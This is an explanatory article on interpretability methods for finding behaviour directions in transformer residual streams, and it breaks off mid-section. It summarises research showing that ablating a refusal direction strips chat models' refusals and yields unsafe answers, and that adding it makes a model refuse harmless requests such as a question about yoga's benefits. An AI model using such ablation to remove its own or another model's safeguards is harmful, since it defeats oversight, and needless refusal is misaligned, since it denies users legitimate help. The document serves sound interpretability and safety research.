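# Finding behaviour-specific directions in the residual stream of transformer language models

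## What does it mean for a behaviour to have a direction in the residual stream?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. While computing these probabilities, the model holds its working state as long lists of numbers. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of d dimensions. Researchers have found that some behaviours, such as refusing a request, producing toxic text, inventing facts or flattering the user, are associated with particular directions in this space, called behaviour directions. In the simplest cases, the state lies further along the direction when the behaviour is present, and pushing the state along it makes the behaviour more frequent, but either finding can hold without the other.

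### A running sum

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers. The width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. A standard MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to d numbers.

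Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update, and the layer adds the update to what was already there. If h is the vector at one position as it enters the layer, then

h′ = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

and h″ goes on to the next layer. (Attn also takes in the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) Norm is a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard size, so that attention and the MLP respond to where it points and hardly at all to how long it is. Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm, because the normalisation comes before each part and never touches the sum itself. A layer therefore has three branches: the skip path, which copies the vector unchanged, the attention branch and the MLP branch.

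Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called the running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the two equations through the whole stack, which shows that the stream at any layer is the embedding plus all attention and MLP outputs so far. The distance the stream extends along a given direction is therefore also a sum, and one can work out how much each component contributed to it. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain MLP neurons and attention heads do this cancelling.

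The same paper gives a reason for studying directions rather than single coordinates. Nothing in the architecture singles out the d coordinates of the stream. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave as before. Training can still leave a few coordinates with unusual statistics, but there is no reason to expect a behaviour such as toxicity to correspond to a single coordinate.

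### Working with a direction

The dot product of two vectors, written v·h, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself. A direction is a vector for which only orientation matters, so we scale v to length one, making it a unit vector. Then v·h is the component of h along v, which is how far h extends in that direction, and is negative if h extends the opposite way. The projection of h onto v is the vector (v·h)v, the part of h that lies along v. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

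The model's final matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product u·h, where h is the final, normalised state of the residual stream. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Guda (2026) observes in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that computation occupies thousands of dimensions but can affect the next token only through its alignment with these unembedding vectors.

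Research on behaviour directions often uses two interventions. Both change an activation h, the value of the stream at one layer and one token position, while the model is running. Activation addition replaces h with h + a v, where a sets the strength and the added vector is called a steering vector. Directional ablation replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which removes the component along v and leaves the rest.

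In a three-dimensional example, h = (3, 0, 3) and v = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, so v has unit length. The component is v·h = 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The length of h is √18, about 4.24, so the cosine is 3/4.24, or 0.71. The projection is 3v = (2, 2, 1). Ablation gives (3, 0, 3) − (2, 2, 1) = (1, −2, 2), whose dot product with v is zero. Addition with a = 3 gives (5, 2, 4), whose component along v is 6. Removing a direction can change every coordinate, rather than setting some of them to zero. Here, ablation moved the middle coordinate from 0 to −2.

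The two operations also depend on different properties of v. Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, so the length and sign of v matter. Ablation shifts each activation by an amount that depends on that activation, and replacing v by −v changes nothing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, find both operations in the best-known study of refusal, by Arditi and colleagues (2024). That study estimates one vector by a difference in means (the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another). It adds the vector at its original length in one experiment, and in another rescales it to unit length and projects it out. Both interventions work, but the first is evidence that a vector of a certain length induces refusal, while the second is evidence that a certain line is needed for refusal. Yao and colleagues object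 to reporting these as evidence for a single claim.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that meanings are directions is older than the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied word vectors that a recurrent neural network had learned from broadcast news. The vector from "apple" to "apples" was roughly the same as the vector from "car" to "cars", and "king" − "man" + "woman" landed close to "queen". To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", they computed b − a + c and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. Their best vectors got 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions right, compared with a small fraction of a percent for guessing, but the regularity was inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that a later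 set of word vectors, GloVe, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

The 2021 work on the residual stream gave a reason to apply the idea to transformers. If components communicate by adding vectors to a shared sum and reading them through linear maps, a direction is a natural unit of communication. *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 follow-up from the same group, popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis", which usually refers to the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025.

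Saying that a behaviour has a direction could mean several things. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three senses in which a concept might be linear. In the first, all pairs that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, differ by parallel vectors. In the second, a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, can measure the concept. In the third, adding a fixed vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone. They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's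 state after prompts such as "Long live the" made "queen" more likely than "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

Park and colleagues also proved that the three readings fit together, but only under a suitably redefined dot product, which matters for any method that uses cosines. A model's output probabilities do not change if one transforms the final activations by any invertible matrix and the unembedding vectors by the matching inverse, so training does not determine which angles are correct. Under the ordinary dot product, the vector that measures a concept generally differs from the vector that changes it, and multiplying the first by the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors gives the second. Under the redefined dot product, the two vectors coincide.

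This is the most complete theory available, but it applies only to the last layer and to concepts that single-word pairs can express, so it covers little of what people want from behaviour directions. The essay *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* observes that it is not clear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness that way, and toxicity seems no easier, since it often depends on a whole sentence. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that linear structure arises from next-token training, but only within a simplified mathematical model of text and, again, for the layer just before the output. Experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle of the network, and nobody has a good explanation for this mismatch. Lee and colleagues, for example, cite an experiment on refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and other behaviours,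 in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28.

The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions remains unproven, and its strong version, that they represent every feature this way, is false. Language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, is very hard to refute because any feature that fails the test can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for a specific model, layer, feature and set of inputs. To show why the feature must be chosen carefully, they cite a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy at detecting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% at detecting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move. Barez and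 colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law, which seems right.

### Detection, control and sensitivity

A behaviour's "direction" can mean the direction that distinguishes activations with the behaviour from those without it (a detection direction), the direction that changes the behaviour when added or removed (a control direction), or the direction to which the output is most sensitive (a sensitivity direction). Research on toxic text includes examples of all three.

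For detection, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) averaged the last-layer residual stream over all the tokens of a comment and trained a linear probe to classify the comment as toxic or not. The probe was 94% accurate on held-out data. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained such probes for four models, including Gemma-2-2B, on a collection of 561,808 labelled comments, and all four exceeded 91% accuracy. Such a probe can use any feature that correlates with the label. In an example from Park and colleagues, if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could also pick up maleness.

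Yang and colleagues then tested whether the probe vector could also control toxicity. They subtracted a multiple of it from the final-layer residual stream at every token while the models continued 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. Scores from an automatic toxicity classifier fell by 31% to 47%, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, the average score fell from 0.488 to 0.260, though the text became somewhat less fluent. The direction that detected toxicity was therefore also useful for reducing it.

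A direction that produces a behaviour when added may not be necessary for that behaviour. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) studied individual vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream and that point in a toxic direction. Amplifying these vectors made the output more toxic, but suppressing them had little effect, apparently because the remaining vectors could still combine to produce toxic output.

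Measuring sensitivity requires a behaviour score, a number computed from the model's output that represents the behaviour. The gradient of this score with respect to the residual stream is the direction in which a very small push raises the score fastest. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the log-probability of a toxic token as the score and computed its gradient at the final layer. (At an earlier layer, the gradient also has to pass back through the layers in between, using a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian.) They preferred gradients because directions found by comparing activations may predict toxicity without causing it. This is a fair worry, but a gradient describes only infinitesimal pushes from one particular activation, and it may not describe the effect of an intervention large enough to matter. The evidence that their directions matter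 again comes from an intervention. Removing the directions along which the gradients concentrate cut toxicity by 38% in Mistral-7B.

A made-up example shows how a direction that detects a behaviour can differ from the direction to which the behaviour is most sensitive. Suppose coordinate 1 of a three-dimensional stream tracks how angry a text is, and coordinate 2 tracks how insulting it is. Toxic comments are mostly angry, and differ from clean ones by (4, 1, 0) on average. Suppose also that the logit of an insulting next word equals coordinate 2. The difference (4, 1, 0) separates the comments well, but the sensitivity direction, which is the gradient of the logit, is (0, 1, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.24, so a step of length one along the difference raises the insult logit by 0.24, against 1 for the same step along the gradient. A test of the detection direction would correctly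 show that it controls the behaviour, although nearly all of what it changes is anger. Any direction with a nonzero component along the gradient would pass the same test, so it is usually safer to say "a control direction" than "the control direction".

Yao and colleagues note that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although both are stored as d numbers. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the space, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w) to give the same readings. A gradient transforms as a probe does. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine is therefore valid only after choosing an inner product, which in practice is nearly always the standard Euclidean one.

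### How large a cosine chance produces

Suppose two methods yield directions for toxicity with a cosine similarity of 0.1. This may indicate a much stronger relationship in the residual stream than in three-dimensional space, where it would indicate almost none.

The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. This is because the cosine of two unit vectors is the component of one along the other. If one of them is random, with all orientations equally likely, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. By symmetry, the same holds for the square of its component along any fixed direction. The standard deviation is 0.58 in three dimensions, but for d = 2,304 it is 1/48, or about 0.02, and about 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.04 and 0.04. A cosine of 0.1 is nearly five standard deviations from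 zero, though only 1% of each unit vector's squared length lies along the other.

By the same arithmetic, low cosines are easy to get. Park and colleagues found that concepts which can vary independently, such as language and gender, were nearly orthogonal, and took this as support for their geometry. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that this orthogonality turns up practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect it. A cosine near zero between two behaviour directions would appear if the behaviours were independent, but also if either direction were mostly noise.

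The figure of 1/√d assumes that all orientations are equally likely, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others. If two methods both return vectors from the same 100 dimensions of high variance, chance alone gives cosines of around 0.1. Uneven variance can also make cosines smaller. Across eighteen models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda found that the unembedding vector of the token a model is about to predict lies nearly orthogonal to the main axes along which activations vary. A direction taken from those axes would then have a small cosine with the output direction whether or not it was related to the behaviour. A better baseline than 1/√d, where a study provides one, is the cosines produced by running the same method on shuffled labels or unrelated prompts.

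## How is a direction found by comparing activations?

The most common way to find a behaviour direction is to run the model on two sets of text, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and compare the activations. The simplest comparison is the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first. When researchers use this difference as a steering vector, they often call the method contrastive activation addition (CAA). The hard part is choosing the texts, the layer and the token position, and two reasonable choices can give nearly perpendicular directions for the same behaviour.

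### From two sets of text to one vector

The texts can be prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests, or responses written by the model. They can also be two versions of one prompt. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction for brevity using 540 pairs, each made up of a prompt and the same prompt with an instruction such as "Be concise" at the end. Many studies use fewer pairs. For example, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 per behaviour.

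For behaviours with no natural opposite, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to subtract the average activation over the whole dataset from the average where the behaviour occurs. This gives the same direction as the ordinary difference in means. If a share p of the dataset shows the behaviour, the overall average is pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages with and without the behaviour. Subtracting it from μ₊ leaves (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), which is the difference in means scaled down by a factor of 1 − p.

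The next choice is which token positions to read activations from. Many researchers use the last token of the prompt, because attention can have gathered information from the whole prompt by then and the model is about to begin its reply. In chat models, a fixed template also surrounds each request, so the last few tokens are the same whatever the user wrote. Other researchers average the activations over all the tokens of the response, to capture the behaviour as it happens. A third option is to take the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt's tokens.

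The choice of layer matters more for steering than for detection. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared ten depths in three models. The layer they had chosen in advance, a little before the middle, came within 0.004 of the best layer's AUROC on average. For steering, Kang and colleagues found that vectors for the output language worked best at earlier layers and vectors for brevity at middle ones. The language vectors did almost nothing at the latest layer tested.

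With these choices made, the direction is

r = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

where h(x) is the activation for text x, and the sums run over the n₊ texts with the behaviour and the n₋ texts without it. Averaging is meant to cancel whatever varies from text to text, but with small sets it does so only partly. Suppose the stream has 2,304 coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within each set, and each set has 128 texts. The error in each coordinate of r then has a variance of 2/128, so the whole error vector has a length of about √(2,304 × 2/128) = 6. If the true difference is also 6 long, which is only an eighth of a standard deviation per coordinate, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.71 with the truth.

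The last step is to choose among the candidate vectors. Five token positions and 32 layers, for example, give 160 candidates. The one that does best on the texts used to compute it will do so partly by chance, so careful researchers choose using held-out texts and report results on a third set. They can choose the candidate that best separates the two kinds of text, or the one that changes the model's behaviour most when added or removed.

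### Means, discriminants, probes and principal components

The difference in means, r, ignores how activations vary within each set. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, accounts for this variation. It finds the direction w along which the two averages are farthest apart relative to the spread within each set, by maximising (w·r)² / (wᵀΣw), where Σ is the covariance matrix within the sets. The solution is proportional to Σ⁻¹r. If the spread is the same in all directions, this is the same direction as r.

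In a two-dimensional example, suppose the difference in means is r = (1, 0) and the noise within each set has covariance [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. The inverse of the covariance matrix is [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]] divided by 0.36, so the discriminant direction is proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from r. The second coordinate has the same average in both sets, so it contains no information about the behaviour on its own, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels part of that noise, which reduces the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.6 while the gap between the averages stays at 1.

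| Method | Direction | Angle from difference in means | AUROC with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 |
| Discriminant | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.88 |
| Discriminant, regularised | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.84 |
| First principal component | (1, 0.86) | 41°, the other way | 0.66 |

A discriminant can therefore give a large weight to a coordinate that the behaviour does not move. Sadeghi and Becker state that, in general, multiplying the discriminant by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the difference in means, up to scale. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0).

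In a real model, Σ has thousands of rows, and researchers estimate it from fewer examples than rows, so the estimate has no inverse. They usually regularise it by replacing Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. As λ increases, the resulting direction moves from near the discriminant to the difference in means. (The third row of the table uses λ = 1.) Sadeghi and Becker tested directions across this range for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was best when λ was near the average variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. On the same texts, the difference in means reached only 0.60 to 0.89, but steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in means.

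A logistic probe is a classifier that learns a weight vector w and an offset b so that, for an activation h, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) estimates the probability that the behaviour is present. If both sets of activations are Gaussian with the same covariance, then with unlimited examples w points along the discriminant. With fewer examples than coordinates, many vectors separate the training texts perfectly, and a penalty on large weights determines which one the probe learns. As that penalty shrinks, the direction of w approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two sets.

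Probes and differences in means can give very similar directions. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, for compassion, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest texts overlapped more. According to the paper, the directions differ because training shifts the probe's direction to classify ambiguous cases, whereas the averages give those cases no special weight.

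Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance. It can be applied to all the activations at once or, as *EasySteer* (2025) describes, to the differences within matched pairs. Either way, v and −v explain the same variance, so one has to check which of them corresponds to the behaviour. A larger problem is that the direction of greatest variance may be unrelated to the behaviour. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The difference in means would equal that vector, but PCA would fail to find it because the differences would have no variance.

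How close the first principal component comes to the behaviour's direction depends on the model as well as the behaviour. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the discriminant direction for sycophancy accounted for 84.7% of the variance of the activations in a Llama model and 0.1% in a Gemma model. The first principal component would be close to that direction in Llama but would very likely miss it in Gemma. PCA sometimes works better than a difference in means. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a PCA direction switched a small Qwen model from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, against 11.2% for a difference-in-means direction of matched strength. Language is probably one of the main sources of variance in a mixture of English and Chinese text.

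### One direction per model for refusal

The best-known use of the difference in means, which is also a causal test, comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each template token after the instruction.

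They then selected one vector per model by testing the candidates' effects on 32 further instructions of each kind. Removing the vector had to lower the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests while leaving its predictions on harmless ones nearly unchanged, and adding the vector had to make the model refuse harmless requests. They also excluded the last fifth of the layers, because a direction there might correspond only to the first word of a typical refusal, and suppressing a word would reveal little about how the model arrives at a refusal. The chosen vectors came from between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the network.

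The final tests used new instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but ablating the direction reduced refusals in every model and led to unsafe answers. Adding the vector increased refusals on 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answer. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The paper concludes that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

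This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because a direction that was merely correlated with refusal would not have produced both effects. It doesn't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that "refusal direction" is a functional name and that the vector could represent harm or danger instead, and later work found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. They also call the study an existence proof and describe their selection procedure as heuristic. They scored refusal partly by checking for stock phrases such as "I cannot", but this counts a reply as a refusal even if it apologises and then complies, so they also had a second model judge whether each answer was safe.

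### From a trait description to a vector

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic automated the work of supplying contrasting texts in *Persona Vectors* (2025), for character traits that included evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. In their pipeline, a language model turns an ordinary-language description of a trait into pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation), a list of questions likely to bring out the trait, and a scoring guide for a judge.

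Two later studies reused this pipeline. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used five pairs of system prompts for each trait to draw 400 responses from a small Llama model. One negative prompt told the model to answer with detachment and treat the person's feelings as irrelevant. The judge rated how strongly each response showed the trait from 0 to 100, and the study kept only responses to positive prompts that scored above 50 and responses to negative prompts that scored below 50. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait, also required the judge to rate each response as coherent, and averaged activations over all the tokens of each response.

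The filter is needed because models do not always follow a system prompt. Without it, the vector would partly reflect instructions that the model had ignored. Even with it, the two groups of responses differ in both the trait and the instruction that precedes them, and attention can carry information from that instruction to every response token. A vector for sycophancy may therefore partly represent having been told to flatter, which is absent when a model flatters unprompted.

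Because the process needs only a description of a trait, it extends easily to many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to 240 traits, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses persona vectors to audit open models for 53. It doesn't seem to matter much which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) took prompts from several models, some of them small and open, and the resulting vectors steered LLaMA-3-8B about equally well.

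Chen and colleagues used the vectors for monitoring as well as steering. Projecting the current activation onto a persona vector gives a running estimate of how strongly the trait is present, and can signal a shift before the model writes its reply. They also found that changes in a trait after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, correlated strongly with movement along its vector. Projecting the training data onto the vector beforehand helped flag examples that would cause unwanted changes. These are correlations, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) treats persona vectors as summaries of a representation, not full accounts of a mechanism.

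### Six ways to find a direction for harmful intent

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared methods of detecting harmful requests in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Some of the models were variants that no longer refuse, and harmful intent was just as detectable in them. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on at most 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and chose the layer using a separate set. Three of the evaluation datasets were not used for fitting.

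The six strategies produce two kinds of score. A projection score is the component of the activation along a direction, w·h. An angle score first scales the activation to length one and then measures its angle from a reference direction, so the length of the activation has no influence. Four strategies use projection:

- the difference in means;
- a direction optimised for AUROC;
- the first principal component of the harmless activations;
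- a random direction.

The other two use angles, one measured from a direction fitted to both kinds of prompt and the other from the average harmless activation. Llorente-Saguer optimised for AUROC by starting from the difference in means and adjusting the direction w by gradient ascent to increase the average of σ(w·(x₊ − x₋)) over all pairs of a harmful activation x₊ and a harmless activation x₋. The logistic function σ is a smooth substitute for counting the pairs in which the harmful activation scores higher.

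The three strategies that learned from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts did well. The table gives averages over the 12 models. The last column is the share of harmful prompts that each method catches while wrongly flagging at most 1% of harmless ones.

| Strategy | Score | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for AUROC | projection | 0.982 | 79.7% |
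| Difference in means | projection | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Fitted to both classes | angle | 0.962 | 60.7% |

The last column separates the methods more clearly than AUROC does, because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which would produce too many false alarms to be useful. The principal component and the angle from the harmless average, which use no harmful examples, had an AUROC below 0.78 in every model and caught under 5% of harmful prompts. A random direction, with its sign chosen afterwards to fit the data, had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.74. The two sets of prompts evidently differ along many directions, so an AUROC of 0.7 is weak evidence that a direction is specifically related to harm.

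The two best strategies found almost the same direction, 9 degrees apart on average. Changing how the activations were read made far more difference. On the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared directions from the last token of the prompt with directions from the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. Arditi and colleagues had used the last token. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.29. Each was an excellent detector on activations read the same way.

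Llorente-Saguer tested how separate the last-token and maximum-value directions are by removing one direction and fitting again. Projecting the last-token direction out of last-token activations lowered the AUROC of the best newly fitted direction by 0.19 to 0.40, but projecting it out of maximum-value activations changed AUROC by at most 0.02. He concludes that each protocol yields its own concentrated direction, and that probing does not identify a unique feature that the model uses to recognise harm.

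The conclusion seems right, although the 73-degree angle may exaggerate the disagreement. Taking the maximum of each coordinate produces a vector that may not have occurred at any position in the stream. The result also depends on the individual coordinates, which have no special role in the architecture. Part of the angle may therefore come from the pooling rather than the model. Comparing single tokens at different positions would be a cleaner test.

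### Confounds

A difference in means contains every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it is related to the behaviour. Suppose texts on some topic shift the activation by a vector t. If 90% of the texts with the behaviour are on that topic, compared with 20% of the others, the difference in means includes 0.7t. Adding more texts in the same proportions will not remove this term, because it is a bias rather than noise.

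The bias can come from a very small difference between the two sets of prompts. In AdvBench, Llorente-Saguer's main source of harmful prompts, every prompt ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts ended with punctuation. A classifier that looked only at the final character could separate the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. He removed the punctuation before computing any directions. Without this step, a direction that detected full stops could have been mistaken for a nearly perfect detector of harm.

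In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and drew about 90% of the training examples from one cluster of topics. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept. It had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. Subtracting the component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583, so the original direction still contained information about the concept. This correction requires knowing what the confound is. The method they propose, which keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the others, scored 0.543 without topic labels.

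For harmful requests, the obvious confound is wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that recognised harmful prompts with at least 98% accuracy on data like the training data. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%, so the task did not require understanding harm. The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious, but they classified 83% to 100% correctly when the same innocent requests were paraphrased, so they had evidently learned how the harmful prompts were phrased.

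The probes had also learned to respond to individual words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Llorente-Saguer's optimised direction, however, separated harmful prompts from XSTest with an average AUROC of at least 0.975. Both results can hold because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Innocent questions with alarming words may score below harmful ones and still lie above a threshold set using everyday requests. The studies also used different layers and classifiers.

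The standard way to keep other differences out of the direction is to match the texts in pairs that differ only in the behaviour, but such pairs are hard to write. In one example from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), the formal prompt asks for a professional email about quarterly performance, and the informal one asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The pair differs in medium and reader as well as formality. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs, with 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait that match in length, topic and syntax.

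*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) pairs each emotional scene with a neutral one that has the same characters, objects, setting and sentence structure, and is about the same length. Length and topic therefore can't explain a difference between the average activations of the two sets. But the neutral scene also lacks the threat or loss that caused the emotion, so a fear direction found from these pairs might actually represent danger. Separating fear from danger would require scenes in which someone is in danger but unafraid, or afraid when there is no danger.

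## How do gradients show what a behaviour is sensitive to?

Comparing activations at a chosen layer does not show how later layers use them, so it cannot distinguish a direction that drives a behaviour from one that merely accompanies it. Gradients account for the later layers because they are calculated backwards through them, from a behaviour score computed at the output.

### From a behaviour score to a direction

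A simple behaviour score s for refusal is the logit of a word that often begins a refusal minus the logit of a word that often begins an answer. If the two words have unembedding vectors u₁ and u₂, then s = (u₁ − u₂)·h_L, where h_L is the final, normalised state of the stream. The vector y = u₁ − u₂ is the behaviour's direction at the output. If a score is not a weighted sum of the coordinates of h_L, such as a log-probability, y is the gradient of the score with respect to h_L.

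To carry y back to an earlier layer l, suppose we add a small vector δ to the stream there. The layers in between turn δ into a change of about Jδ in h_L. Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of coordinate i of h_L with respect to coordinate j of h_l. The score therefore changes by about y·(Jδ), which equals (Jᵀy)·δ. The vector

g_l = Jᵀy

is the gradient of the score at layer l, and multiplying by Jᵀ pulls y back to that layer. Of all pushes of the same small length, the one along g_l raises the score most.

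For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, and a later layer keeps both but adds three times the first to the second. Then J = [[1, 0], [3, 1]]. If the score is the second coordinate at the output, y = (0, 1) and Jᵀy = (3, 1). At the earlier layer, the score is three times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second, although at the output it depends only on the second. The 1 comes from the skip path and the 3 from the layer's own computation. The gradient in a real model can be split in the same way.

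With 2,304 coordinates, J has over five million entries, but we can compute the gradient without writing out J. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, multiplies y by each layer's transposed Jacobian in turn. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every layer and every token position, including earlier positions that affect the output through attention.

A gradient measures an effect within the network, whereas a difference in means measures a correlation between activations and labels. If we record the activations at layer l on two sets of texts and then replace all later layers with random weights, the gradient changes completely, but the difference in means stays the same even though the model can no longer refuse or flatter anyone. The drawback of a gradient is that it takes little account of which activations occur, so it may point in a direction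 along which ordinary text never moves the residual stream.

### Concept activation vectors

The dot product g_l·v combines the two kinds of information. If v is a unit vector found by comparing activations, the product is the rate at which the score rises as the stream moves along v. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced this method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether a network's zebra score depended on stripes, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, they computed the dot product of this vector with the gradient of the zebra logit, then reported the share of photographs for which the product was positive.

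Any vector produces such a share, so the researchers retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, against different random images and kept a concept only if its average share differed significantly from one half. A single run would not have been enough because, if the gradient is nearly the same for all zebras, its dot product with any fixed vector nearly always has the same sign, and a meaningless vector can score 0% or 100%. Stripes for zebras and the colour red for fire engines were among the results that passed.

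As *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out, a large dot product shows that the gradient aligns with the concept's vector, but not how much the concept contributed to the decision. For example, a network can be highly sensitive to stripes when classifying a picture that has none.

### Features upstream of refusal

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, the write-up of a short research project, uses the pull-back to study how a model comes to refuse. The researchers used the method of Arditi and colleagues to compute a refusal direction for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Their behaviour score was the residual stream's component along this direction at layer 15 and the last token of the prompt template. They then took the gradient of this score at layer 5.

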